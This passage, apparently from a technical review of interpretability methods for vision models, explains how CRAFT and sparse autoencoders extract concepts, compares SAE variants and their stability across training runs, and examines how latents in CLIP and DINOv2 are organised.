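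In a harder test of CRAFT, participants had to learn to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, and the groups for ACE and CRAFT had 22 to 32 people. The classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves, kit foxes from red foxes, and one type of leaf from another. The husky task tested whether people could spot a bias, and the fox task tested whether they could understand complicated errors. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

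| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Best ordinary heat map for each task | 82 | 85 | 60 |
| ACE | 71 | 79 | 47 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 85 | 85 | 53 |
| CRAFT, crops and heat maps | 94 | 86 | 52 |

CRAFT helped people greatly with huskies and wolves. With leaves, people who used CRAFT did better than those who had no explanation, but only about one point better than those who used the best heat map. With foxes, no method helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. The comparison is also less direct than it looks in the table, because Fel, Picard and colleagues list new participants only for ACE and CRAFT, and the other rows apparently come from an earlier study with the same design.

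### Why larger dictionaries took over

ACE, ICE and CRAFT normally learn a separate dictionary for each class. With 25 atoms for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CRAFT would produce 25,000 atoms, not far short of the 32,000 in the DINOv2 dictionary described earlier. But CRAFT's concepts for "chain saw" include vegetation and tree trunks, which could appear again as separate atoms in many other outdoor classes, and the method would not identify them as the same concepts. Self-supervised networks such as DINOv2 also make no class predictions that could be used to sort the images.

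NMF is also limited to non-negative activations. Convolutional layers that end in ReLU produce these, but vision transformer tokens generally contain negative values, which variants of NMF can handle.

The main practical reason for using sparse autoencoders was scale. Fel, Lubana and colleagues point out that the usual algorithms for clustering, PCA and NMF do not learn from small batches of data as neural networks do. Small-batch versions of these algorithms exist, so the advantage is partly convenience. Sparse autoencoders, which compute the codes with a learned encoder, can train on hundreds of millions of tokens. On four large vision models, they reconstructed activations more accurately than two variants of NMF at the same sparsity. However, their dictionaries changed more from one training run to the next.

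The older ideas remain in use. *CBM-Bench* (2026) includes a 2025 method that clusters image segments as ACE does, but with a modern segmentation model and CLIP's activations. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) solves for each activation's code directly, as CRAFT does for a new image. Across two vision and two language models, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent between training runs than the average of six sparse autoencoders.

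## How do sparse autoencoders break activations into concepts?

CRAFT has to solve for the code of each new image, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes it in one step. Vision researchers have mostly borrowed their SAE designs from work on language models, such as *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million dictionary entries on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet.

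### One patch token, step by step

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder, which turns the code into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is called a latent. Its row in W_enc is the direction used to detect the concept in an activation, and its column in W_dec, called its atom, is the direction used to add the concept to the reconstruction. As with CAVs, the two directions can differ. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a typical example in vision, with 768 numbers in each patch token and 8,192 latents.

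In the original design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which makes active latents costly, and λ sets its size.

The two-unit layer from earlier has atoms for "striped", "wheel" and "dog" spaced 120 degrees apart. Suppose the encoder's rows equal these atoms, each latent has an encoder bias of −0.1, the decoder has no bias, and a patch token is (1.1, 0.1).

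1. The dot products with the three rows are 1.1, −0.46 and −0.64. Adding the bias gives 1.0, −0.56 and −0.74.
2. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the code is (1, 0, 0) and only "striped" is active.
3. The decoder multiplies the striped atom by 1 and returns (1, 0).
4. The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With λ = 0.05 the penalty is also 0.05, so the loss is 0.07.

The L1 penalty makes the SAE understate the strength of every concept it detects, an effect called shrinkage. If only the striped latent is active, with strength z, the loss for this token is (1.1 − z)² + 0.01 + 0.05z. This is lowest at z = 1.075, although z = 1.1 would give the best reconstruction. The penalty may also reduce a faint concept's strength to zero.

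Training could also get around the penalty by doubling the length of every atom and halving every latent, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers prevent this by fixing each atom's length at 1 or, as Templeton and colleagues did, by multiplying each latent by its atom's length when computing the penalty.

### Ways to keep most latents at zero

Most later variants change how the SAE limits the active latents. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, summarise the main ones:

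- **TopK** keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids shrinkage.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so a crowded patch can use more of them than a patch of blank wall.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.
- **Matryoshka** SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

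The table applies the first three rules to the same two patches. The four numbers are the values for "striped", "wheel", "grass" and "dog".

| Rule | Crowded patch | Plain patch |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU only | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, 2 per patch on average | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0 |

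In a Matryoshka SAE, the first group of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own, then the first two groups must do so together, and so on. The loss is the sum of these reconstruction errors. A small first group can keep its error low only by covering broad concepts, which leaves the details to later groups.

All these encoders compute every latent from the original activation at once, which is a disadvantage when atoms overlap. For example, if a patch contains stripes at strength 1 and a wheel at strength 0.6, its activation in the two-unit layer is (0.7, 0.52). The dot products with the atoms are 0.7 for stripes and only 0.1 for the wheel.

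*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the one-step encoder with an older algorithm called matching pursuit, which picks the atom with the largest dot product, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on what remains. Here it first picks stripes at 0.7, leaving (0, 0.52). The wheel's dot product with this remainder is 0.45, more than four times its original value, so the second step picks the wheel. After two more steps the totals are 0.93 for stripes and 0.56 for the wheel, and further steps approach the true values of 1 and 0.6.

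The resulting MP-SAE reconstructed activations from DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on class labels better than the other SAEs at similar sparsity. An extra step never increases the error, so a researcher can change the number of active latents after training. A TopK SAE often gets worse when k differs from its training value. MP-SAE is slower, however, because every step has to search the whole dictionary again.

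TopK also has a weakness that a penalty can reduce. Because it discards all but the k largest values, training does little to keep the discarded values low. A latent can therefore stay just below the cutoff on many unrelated images and occasionally pass it. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) added an L1 penalty on only the discarded values, so it doesn't directly shrink the selected ones. They measured how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. For a class-trained transformer on ImageNet with k = 32, average similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.47 with no loss of reconstruction quality. For SigLIP2, a later version of SigLIP, it rose only from 0.586 to 0.594, so the benefit depends heavily on the network.

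Their second penalty divides the sum of a token's latent activations by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 2 for four equally active latents and 1 for a single active latent, however strong the activations are. Lowering it concentrates activation in fewer latents. The penalty made reconstruction less sensitive to changes in k, but usually left more latents unused.

### Choices specific to vision

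Unlike a language model, a vision transformer usually has at least two kinds of token. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of a CLIP and a DINO transformer. For CLIP, they trained separate SAEs on all tokens, on patch tokens alone and on the class token alone. An SAE on patch tokens can show where in an image a concept appears. An SAE on the class token describes the image as a whole and takes much less compute to train, because each image supplies one activation instead of dozens or hundreds.

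A single SAE trained on all tokens may reconstruct the class token poorly. *Archetypal SAE* found that reconstruction error in DINOv2 was similar across tokens except for the class token, where it was highest. The class token is one of 261 tokens per image, so it has little influence on the total loss.

The best token to train on also changes with depth. In CLIP, the share of latents that ever became active rose in later layers for SAEs trained on the class token and fell for those trained on patch tokens. Joseph and colleagues interpret this as information moving from the patches to the class token.

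Dictionary size varies widely between studies. Fel and colleagues usually used 5 times as many atoms as the activation had dimensions, *From Flat to Hierarchical* used 25 times as many, and Joseph and colleagues used 64 times as many (49,152). Researchers can't choose a size by reconstruction error, because adding atoms normally lowers it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. When they compared latents with labelled concepts, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but reacted less reliably when one attribute of an image changed.

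Nobody knows how many latents should be active. Joseph and colleagues' L1-trained SAEs used 500 or more per patch in CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per token in SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small. Part of the reason may be that CLIP divides an image into only about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many. Joseph and colleagues point out that dividing 500 by 20 gives 25, which is within the GPT-2 range. The comparison is loose, because an image and a full page of text may not contain equally many concepts.

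The figure of 500 also isn't a count of the concepts in a patch, because it depends on λ. The large DINOv2 dictionary described earlier allowed only 8 active atoms for each token. But forcing a low number has a drawback too, because Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic latents in SAEs limited to 64 or 128 active latents.

### Working out what a latent means

Researchers interpret a latent much as they interpret a unit, starting with the images that activate it most. Patch tokens also show where in each image the latent is active, which can change the interpretation. Fel and colleagues found a DINOv2 latent that was active on barbers but not on their customers, although both appear in the same photographs. A ranking of whole images would have suggested "barber shop". They also found latents for the shadows of dogs and for the edges of petals. These are chosen examples from a dictionary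 of 16,000 latents, so they don't show how many of the others are equally clear.

Researchers can name a CLIP latent using its atom, because CLIP places images and text in the same space. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's final image vectors. They computed CLIP's text vector for each of 20,000 common English words and gave each latent the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to its atom. (The paper's formula selects the lowest, which is evidently a misprint.) A latent named "asleep" was active for sleeping animals of several species. The method requires atoms in the shared space, so it doesn't directly apply to CLIP's earlier layers or to DINOv2.

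Even a meaningless latent has a nearest word. Rao and colleagues therefore asked people to judge latents with high, medium and low similarity to their names. The lower the similarity, the less the top images had in common, so low similarity is a useful warning that a latent may mean nothing. The latents were also more consistent than CLIP's own units, named with CLIP-Dissect.

As with CLIP-Dissect, the word list limits the precision of the names. The method named two latents "bridges", but changed the names to "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" when Rao and colleagues added those phrases to the list. Without "bridges" in the list, it named them "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a well-known arch bridge and a well-known suspension bridge, respectively. On a set of scene photographs with labelled attributes, the named latents overlapped with the labels by 18.3%, while searching for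 each attribute directly with CLIP reached 22.0%. Someone who already has a list of concepts may therefore not need an SAE, but an SAE can reveal concepts nobody thought to list.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which learns its dictionary, SpLiCE, introduced by Usha Bhalla and colleagues in 2024, uses a fixed list of text vectors. SpLiCE solves for a few weights that reconstruct an image's vector from that list. Every dictionary entry has a name from the start, but a concept missing from the list can be represented only as a mixture of listed words.

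### Latents that die, split, absorb or merge

A dead latent never becomes active. When a latent is at zero, the reconstruction doesn't depend on its weights, so training can't improve them and the latent may never recover. Templeton and colleagues found that 2% of latents were dead in a dictionary of about 1 million latents, 35% in one of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million. The number of live latents still rose, from about 1 million to 2.7 million and then 11.7 million. They counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, so their count could include some latents for very rare concepts.

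The usual remedy for dead latents is an extra loss that trains them to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With this loss, the ordinary TopK SAEs that Jacquier and colleagues trained each averaged at most 200 dead latents out of 8,192.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) instead requires the dot product of each latent's encoder row and atom to be exactly 1. If an activation consists of one atom at strength 3, its latent's encoder row then gives 3, apart from any bias. Without the condition, many latents had a dot product near zero, meaning that the direction they detected was unrelated to the one they added to the reconstruction. The change reduced dead latents from about 20% to almost none in small dictionaries, but Brzozowski and Chung tested it only on language models.

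Even latents that do activate can divide concepts in ways a person would not. In feature splitting, several latents split one concept between them, as when two latents both respond to bridges. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose, since a person may want to distinguish types of bridge.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "spotted" are perpendicular, and a Dalmatian has both at strength 1. Using two latents gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single "Dalmatian" latent halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41. Training may therefore produce a Dalmatian latent and leave the "dog" latent inactive on Dalmatians. The "dog" latent's top images would all still show dogs, so they wouldn't reveal that it misses Dalmatians. TopK creates a similar incentive, because the combined latent uses one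 of the k active latents instead of two.

Sparsity can also lead an SAE to merge concepts. If two concepts nearly always occur together, encoding the pair with one latent is sparser than using two, so the SAE may never learn them separately.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested absorption on artificial data with 20 known concepts. Eleven were general, and three of these had three more specific concepts each. L1 and BatchTopK SAEs shifted the specific atoms towards their general ones, as expected from absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart, but its atoms for related specific concepts pointed partly away from each other. Only MP-SAE recovered the relations both between and within levels, and it too got worse when concepts on the same level overlapped strongly.

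### Does a second run find the same concepts?

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same activations gives two dictionaries. To compare them, Fel and colleagues pair each atom in one with a different atom in the other, choosing the pairs that make the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

stability = max over pairings π of (1/c) Σ Dᵢ · D′_π(i)

Here c is the number of atoms, each of length 1, and π(i) is the partner of atom i. Identical dictionaries score 1 even if their atoms are in a different order.

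TopK SAEs with 2,000 atoms, trained on DINOv2 and differing only in the random seed, scored 0.54. In one comparison, the second most important concept for rabbits had no close match in the other run, where the most similar concept had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

An average score near 0.5 doesn't by itself show how many concepts remain. Fel and colleagues say that, as a first approximation, it means half remain and the other half are new. That would be true if half the pairs were identical and half perpendicular, but the score would also be 0.5 if every pair were 60 degrees apart, in which case no atom would have a close match. If a match requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, a score of 0.54 could mean that anywhere from none to about three quarters of the atoms have a match. Even two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.1, because each atom has many possible partners.

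Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual pairs of latents, but only in language models (Pythia-160M, Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 and SmolLM). They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and atom each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same latent in the other SAE. Two SAEs trained on Pythia, with about 32,000 latents each, shared 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama, the figure was 30%. The similarities formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so a percentage of shared latents is meaningful for these models. Testing whether this also holds in vision would require the same check on DINOv2.

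Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses concepts that another would find. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and Fel and colleagues saw the same difference on DINOv2, with scores of 0.71 for L1 and 0.54 for TopK. However, Xiangchen Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent in the language-model settings they tested in 2025, so it isn't settled which type is more consistent.

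### Keeping atoms close to real activations

Fel and colleagues suspected that the dictionaries varied because atoms could point anywhere, including in directions that no real activation takes. Their archetypal SAE restricts each atom to the convex hull of the activations, the set of all their weighted averages. With three activations in a plane, for example, the hull is the triangle between them. In symbols,

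D = WA

where the rows of A are activations and each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1.

DINOv2 produces hundreds of millions of tokens, far too many for W. Fel and colleagues therefore used k-means clustering to replace them with 32,000 cluster centres, C. These centres don't reach the outer edge of the data, so a relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance outside their hull:

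D = WC + Λ

Each row of Λ has a length of at most δ. This allowance may also help with concepts that never occur alone. For example, if every wheel patch contains some road, no average of real patches can represent the wheel without the road.

The table gives the results on DINOv2. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of NMF that accept negative activations.

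| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE appeared to combine the accuracy of a TopK SAE with the stability of NMF. Fel and colleagues added two benchmarks to check whether its atoms were also better.

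The plausibility benchmark measures how closely a classifier's weight vector for each class aligns with the nearest atom, averaged over all classes. With 32,000 atoms, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.56 on the convolutional network ConvNeXt and 0.50 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.17 and 0.29 for TopK. The advantage depended on the number of atoms and on δ. With 512 atoms and the same δ, the relaxed version did worse than TopK on ConvNeXt.

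For the identifiability benchmark, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They gave the dictionary exactly one atom per object, then measured how accurately the best latent for each object indicated whether that object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE scored 0.95 and TopK scored 0.81. Always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on the set, so 0.81 is weaker than it looks. The archetypal SAE's lead is large, but the test is unusually easy in one respect, because nobody knows the number of concepts in a real network in advance.

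### The effect of a shared starting point

The stability result has a simpler explanation. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) noticed that every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its atoms. The dictionaries were identical before training, so their similarity afterwards doesn't show that training brought them together.

To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting atoms. They used Fel and colleagues' public example, which contains DINOv2 patch tokens from photographs of rabbits. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the paired atoms, so a lower distance means more stability.

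| SAE | Distance between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| TopK, same cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one once it had the same start. Brzozowski and Chung then gave both kinds random starts on Pythia-160M. After 50 million tokens, the distance between archetypal dictionaries had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, and the distance between ordinary TopK dictionaries had fallen to 0.17. This distance differs slightly from the earlier one because it lets several atoms share a partner. The dictionaries therefore came to agree without being restricted to the hull, and the restriction slowed that agreement.

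Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine similarity can make atoms look more alike than they are. The average similarity between different cluster centres in DINOv2 was 0.30, because all the activations share a large common component. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average similarity to about zero. Fel and colleagues report standardising the data, which would remove this component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

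The vision test covered only one class of images and one set of training options, so the hull might still help elsewhere. The test also doesn't overturn the results of the two benchmarks, though neither benchmark included a TopK SAE that started from the cluster centres. A shared starting point is useful in practice because it lets two teams obtain nearly the same dictionary. But because the researchers built in that agreement at the start, it isn't evidence that the concepts belong to the network.

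Unstable atoms may still reflect real structure in the network. Suppose a network represents a property, such as the angle of an object, in a plane instead of along one direction. One run might cover the plane with atoms at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with atoms at 45 and 135 degrees. Each atom's best match in the other run would have a similarity of only 0.71, although both runs had found the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this kind of structure in a large study of SAEs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Stable latents accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually, but reflected low-dimensional regions that recurred between runs.

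It may be possible to identify stable latents without training several SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would reappear in others, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 using only how often each latent was active. In the same experiments, stability also depended on k, the number of latents active at once. After 1 billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256. If vision SAEs behave similarly, raising k to capture everything in a patch could produce a dictionary with almost no latents that reappear in other runs.

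## How are the concepts inside a vision model organised?

A dictionary is an unordered list, so it may contain one atom for dogs and another for Dalmatians without indicating that the two are related. To find such relations, researchers compare latents with human-made taxonomies, check which latents are active together, and measure the angles between atoms.

### Do latents match the categories in WordNet?

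ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree, with Pembroke corgi under corgi and corgi under dog. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used this tree to test SAEs trained on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2. For each latent, they listed the classes on which it was active and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. They then computed two numbers:

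- **Height** is the average number of steps up the tree from those classes to the category. It shows how general the category is.
- **Coverage** is the share of the category's classes on which the latent is active.

Suppose a category contains ten classes of dog. A latent that is active on all ten has a coverage of 1, and one active on eight has a coverage of 0.8. A single unrelated class can sharply lower a latent's coverage, even if the latent otherwise fits the category well. If a latent is active on all ten dog classes and also on trucks, the smallest category that contains all eleven might span all 1,000 classes, and coverage drops to 0.011.

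| | Number examined | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's own units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

Latents passed the stricter threshold for matching categories about 80 times as often as random directions did. The test would have failed if the two had matched equally often. None of DINOv2's own units passed, though about 60 would have if they had passed at the same rate as latents. Only about one latent in 1,000 passed, partly because latents in the early layers were rarely active.

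A latent active on a single class always has a coverage of 1, so only latents active on several classes are evidence of a hierarchy. At layer 24, most latents were active either on one class or on many unrelated ones. At layer 36, 90 latents completely covered a category with several classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that ImageNet's hierarchy appears in DINOv2's later layers.

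These matches don't show that DINOv2 has learned a taxonomy, because whales look alike and a network that groups images by appearance would also group them together. Low coverage isn't necessarily a failure either. WordNet sorts things by kind, so a latent for round yellow objects would score badly even if its meaning were clear.

### Nested dictionaries and the tree of life

A Matryoshka SAE ought to produce a hierarchy more directly, since its smallest dictionary has to cover everything with a few broad concepts. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things sorted by species. They nested dictionaries of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, matching the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection.

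To measure how specific a latent was, they took the 16 images that activated it most. For every pair of these images, they found the most specific taxonomic group containing both species and recorded its depth in the tree. If the nesting followed biology, the average depth should rise from each level of the dictionary to the next. The averages were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06.

Pach and colleagues conclude that the nested dictionary can be aligned with the human taxonomy, but the evidence is weak. Average depth fell from the first level to the second, although the first average is unreliable because that level has only three latents. From the first level to the last, depth rose by only 0.73, whereas a dictionary that matched kingdoms at one end and families at the other should have shown a rise of several ranks. The measure may hide some structure, because a latent that responds to all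 animals could have 16 very similar birds as its top images and so look more specific than it is.

### What a hierarchy of latents has to do

People expect a hierarchy to do more than match a taxonomy. If "tennis racket" comes under "tennis", for example, then "tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) turns such expectations into measurements that need no human taxonomy. The parent (the more general latent) should respond to a more varied set of images than its children do, and the children should resemble each other. On images where a child is active, the parent should usually be at least as strongly active, and the two activations should rise and fall together. When the parent is active, at least one of its children often should be too.

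Grandien and colleagues tested six kinds of SAE with about 6,100 latents each. Most of these SAEs don't specify which latents are parents, so they linked two latents as parent and child when the parent was active at least 90% of the time that the child was, giving more weight to strong activations. For an ordinary TopK SAE on CLIP, the links covered about a third of the latents. The children were usually more specific than their parents and resembled each other, but nearly all the hierarchies had only two levels, and parents were often active without any of their children.

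The activation strengths of parent and child latents were also inconsistent. In ordinary absorption, a parent latent such as "dog" switches off when its child, "Dalmatian", is on. Grandien and colleagues found a softer form, in which both are active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Matryoshka SAEs reduced the ordinary form but did not remove the softer one. A variant that nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionary sizes produced by far the deepest hierarchies, with about a third of its linked latents at the third level or below.

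Another design, H-SAE, fixes the hierarchy in advance by giving each of 361 parents exactly 16 children. Its parents and children were reliably active together, as the design requires. The children were also meant to be more specific than their parents, but they almost never were.

The MP-SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* had done best at recovering a known hierarchy from artificial data. On CLIP, it reconstructed activations better than the other five, leaving 6% of the variation unexplained compared with 11% for TopK, but the procedure found no links between its latents. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which subtracts each atom it picks and so makes similar atoms less likely to be picked next. A test based on joint activity therefore puts MP-SAE at a disadvantage. The result still casts some doubt on the claim that MP-SAE extracts hierarchies, because a general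 concept and its special cases ought to be active together. When Grandien and colleagues linked latents by a different similarity measure, they got a graph for MP-SAE, but the child latents were no more specific than their parents.

Some of the hierarchies that did appear reflect how the network learned. In CLIP, one latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiards look nothing alike, but captions use "pool" for both. Another hierarchy included angels among the birds, presumably because both have wings.

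### Local and image-wide latents

Latents also differ in how much of the image they depend on. A latent labelled "dog" might respond to a patch of fur, or it might combine evidence from the whole animal. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) proposes a measure, the Contextual Dependency Score, to separate these cases in CLIP.

1. Take the five images that activate the latent most.
2. Cut two crops from each image, one of them shifted by a single patch down and to the right. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly.
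3. Map where the latent is active in the shared area of each crop.
4. Find the smallest average distance that the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other, and divide it by the diagonal of the shared area.

A latent that depends only on fur should keep activating on the fur and score close to 0. In CLIP-B/16, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4, so a latent whose activation moves three patches sideways scores 3/18.4, or 0.16. That is just above the threshold of 0.14 that Ro and colleagues used to separate local latents from image-wide ones in that network. They chose the threshold from the distribution of scores, which had one large peak near zero and smaller peaks at higher values. Across three CLIP models, they classified between 15% and 32% of latents as image-wide.

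These latents were mostly active on outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large values. In CLIP-B/16, the total activation of high-scoring latents averaged 83 on outlier tokens and less than 2 on other tokens. Timothée Darcet and colleagues showed in 2023 that large vision transformers turn some patches of plain background into outliers, which lose details of their own patch and store information about the whole image.

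Ro and colleagues then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes on what was left. The table shows ImageNet classification accuracy and a segmentation score (the average IoU between predicted and true regions), both as percentages.

| Patch tokens | Classification, B/16 | Segmentation, B/16 | Classification, L/14 at 336 pixels | Segmentation, L/14 at 336 pixels |
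|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.8 | 25.9 | 80.7 | 24.9 |
| Without high-scoring latents | 75.5 | 26.0 | 82.1 | 24.0 |
| Without low-scoring latents | 64.9 | 11.7 | 82.9 | 15.5 |

Segmentation got much worse without the low-scoring latents. This is less informative than it looks, because segmentation needs every patch and those latents account for about 95% of the activation on ordinary patch tokens in B/16. In the larger model, classification accuracy rose slightly without the low-scoring latents, so what was left must have contained plenty of information about the whole image. Some of that information may have come from the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which was never removed. Ro and colleagues found similar patterns in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3, a transformer trained on class labels.

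The score measures whether a latent stays in place, which isn't quite the same as how much of the image it summarises. A latent for dim lighting that was equally active on every patch would have identical maps in both crops and score 0, although it describes the whole image. A latent with no clear meaning might change position between crops and score high. Some of the high-scoring latents that Ro and colleagues show have top images with little in common.

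### What three tasks read from DINOv2

The DINOv2 dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* is the most detailed map of this kind for a vision network. Fel and colleagues trained it on tokens from 1.4 million images. With 8 of its 32,000 atoms active per token, it explains over 88% of the variation in the activations. They asked which atoms matter for classification, segmentation and depth estimation.

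DINOv2 doesn't perform these tasks itself, so the researchers used linear probes. If a token is approximately z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …, where each D is an atom and each z is that atom's weight, then a probe with weights w outputs approximately z₁(D₁·w) + z₂(D₂·w) + …, plus a constant. An atom's importance is its average z multiplied by its dot product with w. For example, an atom with an average z of 0.5 and a dot product of 2 adds 1 to the output on average. The results therefore describe what a linear probe can extract from DINOv2's tokens, not what DINOv2 itself computes with them.

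Classification drew on the widest range of atoms, probably because it has to produce 1,000 outputs. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important latents was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. Covering the animal suppresses these latents, even though they look like background detectors. Fel and colleagues confirmed this by hiding random parts of each image, using 8,000 masks per explanation, and recording how strongly the latent responded. The response depended most on the region containing the animal, where the latent was inactive.

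They interpret such a latent as a form of negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not at that location. A simpler description is that attention has carried information about the image's contents to the background tokens. Either way, the classifier can use the information there, because it works with the average of the patch tokens alongside the class token, and evidence on a background patch counts as much in that average as evidence on the rabbit. A map of where a latent is active can therefore be misleading, since someone who saw this one might conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

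For segmentation, all of the 50 most important latents were active along the edges of objects, such as the outline of an ear or a tower. For depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most important latents reacted. Three groups stood out:

- **Perspective:** latents that respond to converging lines, and react when the image is warped.
- **Shading:** latents that respond to shadows and gradual changes in light, and react to a blur that removes them.
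- **Texture:** latents that respond to a change from fine detail to smooth areas, and react to several kinds of blur.

Many latents reacted to more than one kind of change, so the groups overlap. People also use all three cues to judge depth from a single photograph, and DINOv2 apparently learned them without any depth measurements.

The most important atoms for a given task were more similar to each other than randomly chosen atoms were. Fel and colleagues think this suggests that each task uses its own small region of activation space. But some similarity is unavoidable, because they selected the atoms for having large dot products with the same probe's weights.

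### Tokens for the whole scene

DINOv2's register tokens let the network store image-wide information without taking over background patches. The hundreds of latents active only on registers fit this role. They respond to lighting, motion blur, wide-angle distortion, shallow focus and the patterns light makes under water, and none seems to represent a particular object.

Only one latent is active exclusively on the class token. It is active for every image and closely matches the vector that marks the token's position, so it identifies the token rather than anything in the image.

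Three other latents are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Position has only two dimensions but is split across three latents, probably because SAE codes can't be negative. Left and right need one latent each, and a low value of "bottom" can stand for the top.

Fel and colleagues also traced how the network represents position from layer to layer. Up to layer 8 of 12, a linear classifier could identify a patch's exact place in the grid, and the directions it used spanned many dimensions. In the final layers, its accuracy fell sharply and the directions lay close to a plane. The network seems to start with something like a separate label for each place and end with rough horizontal and vertical coordinates.

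### Does the dictionary fit the linear hypothesis?

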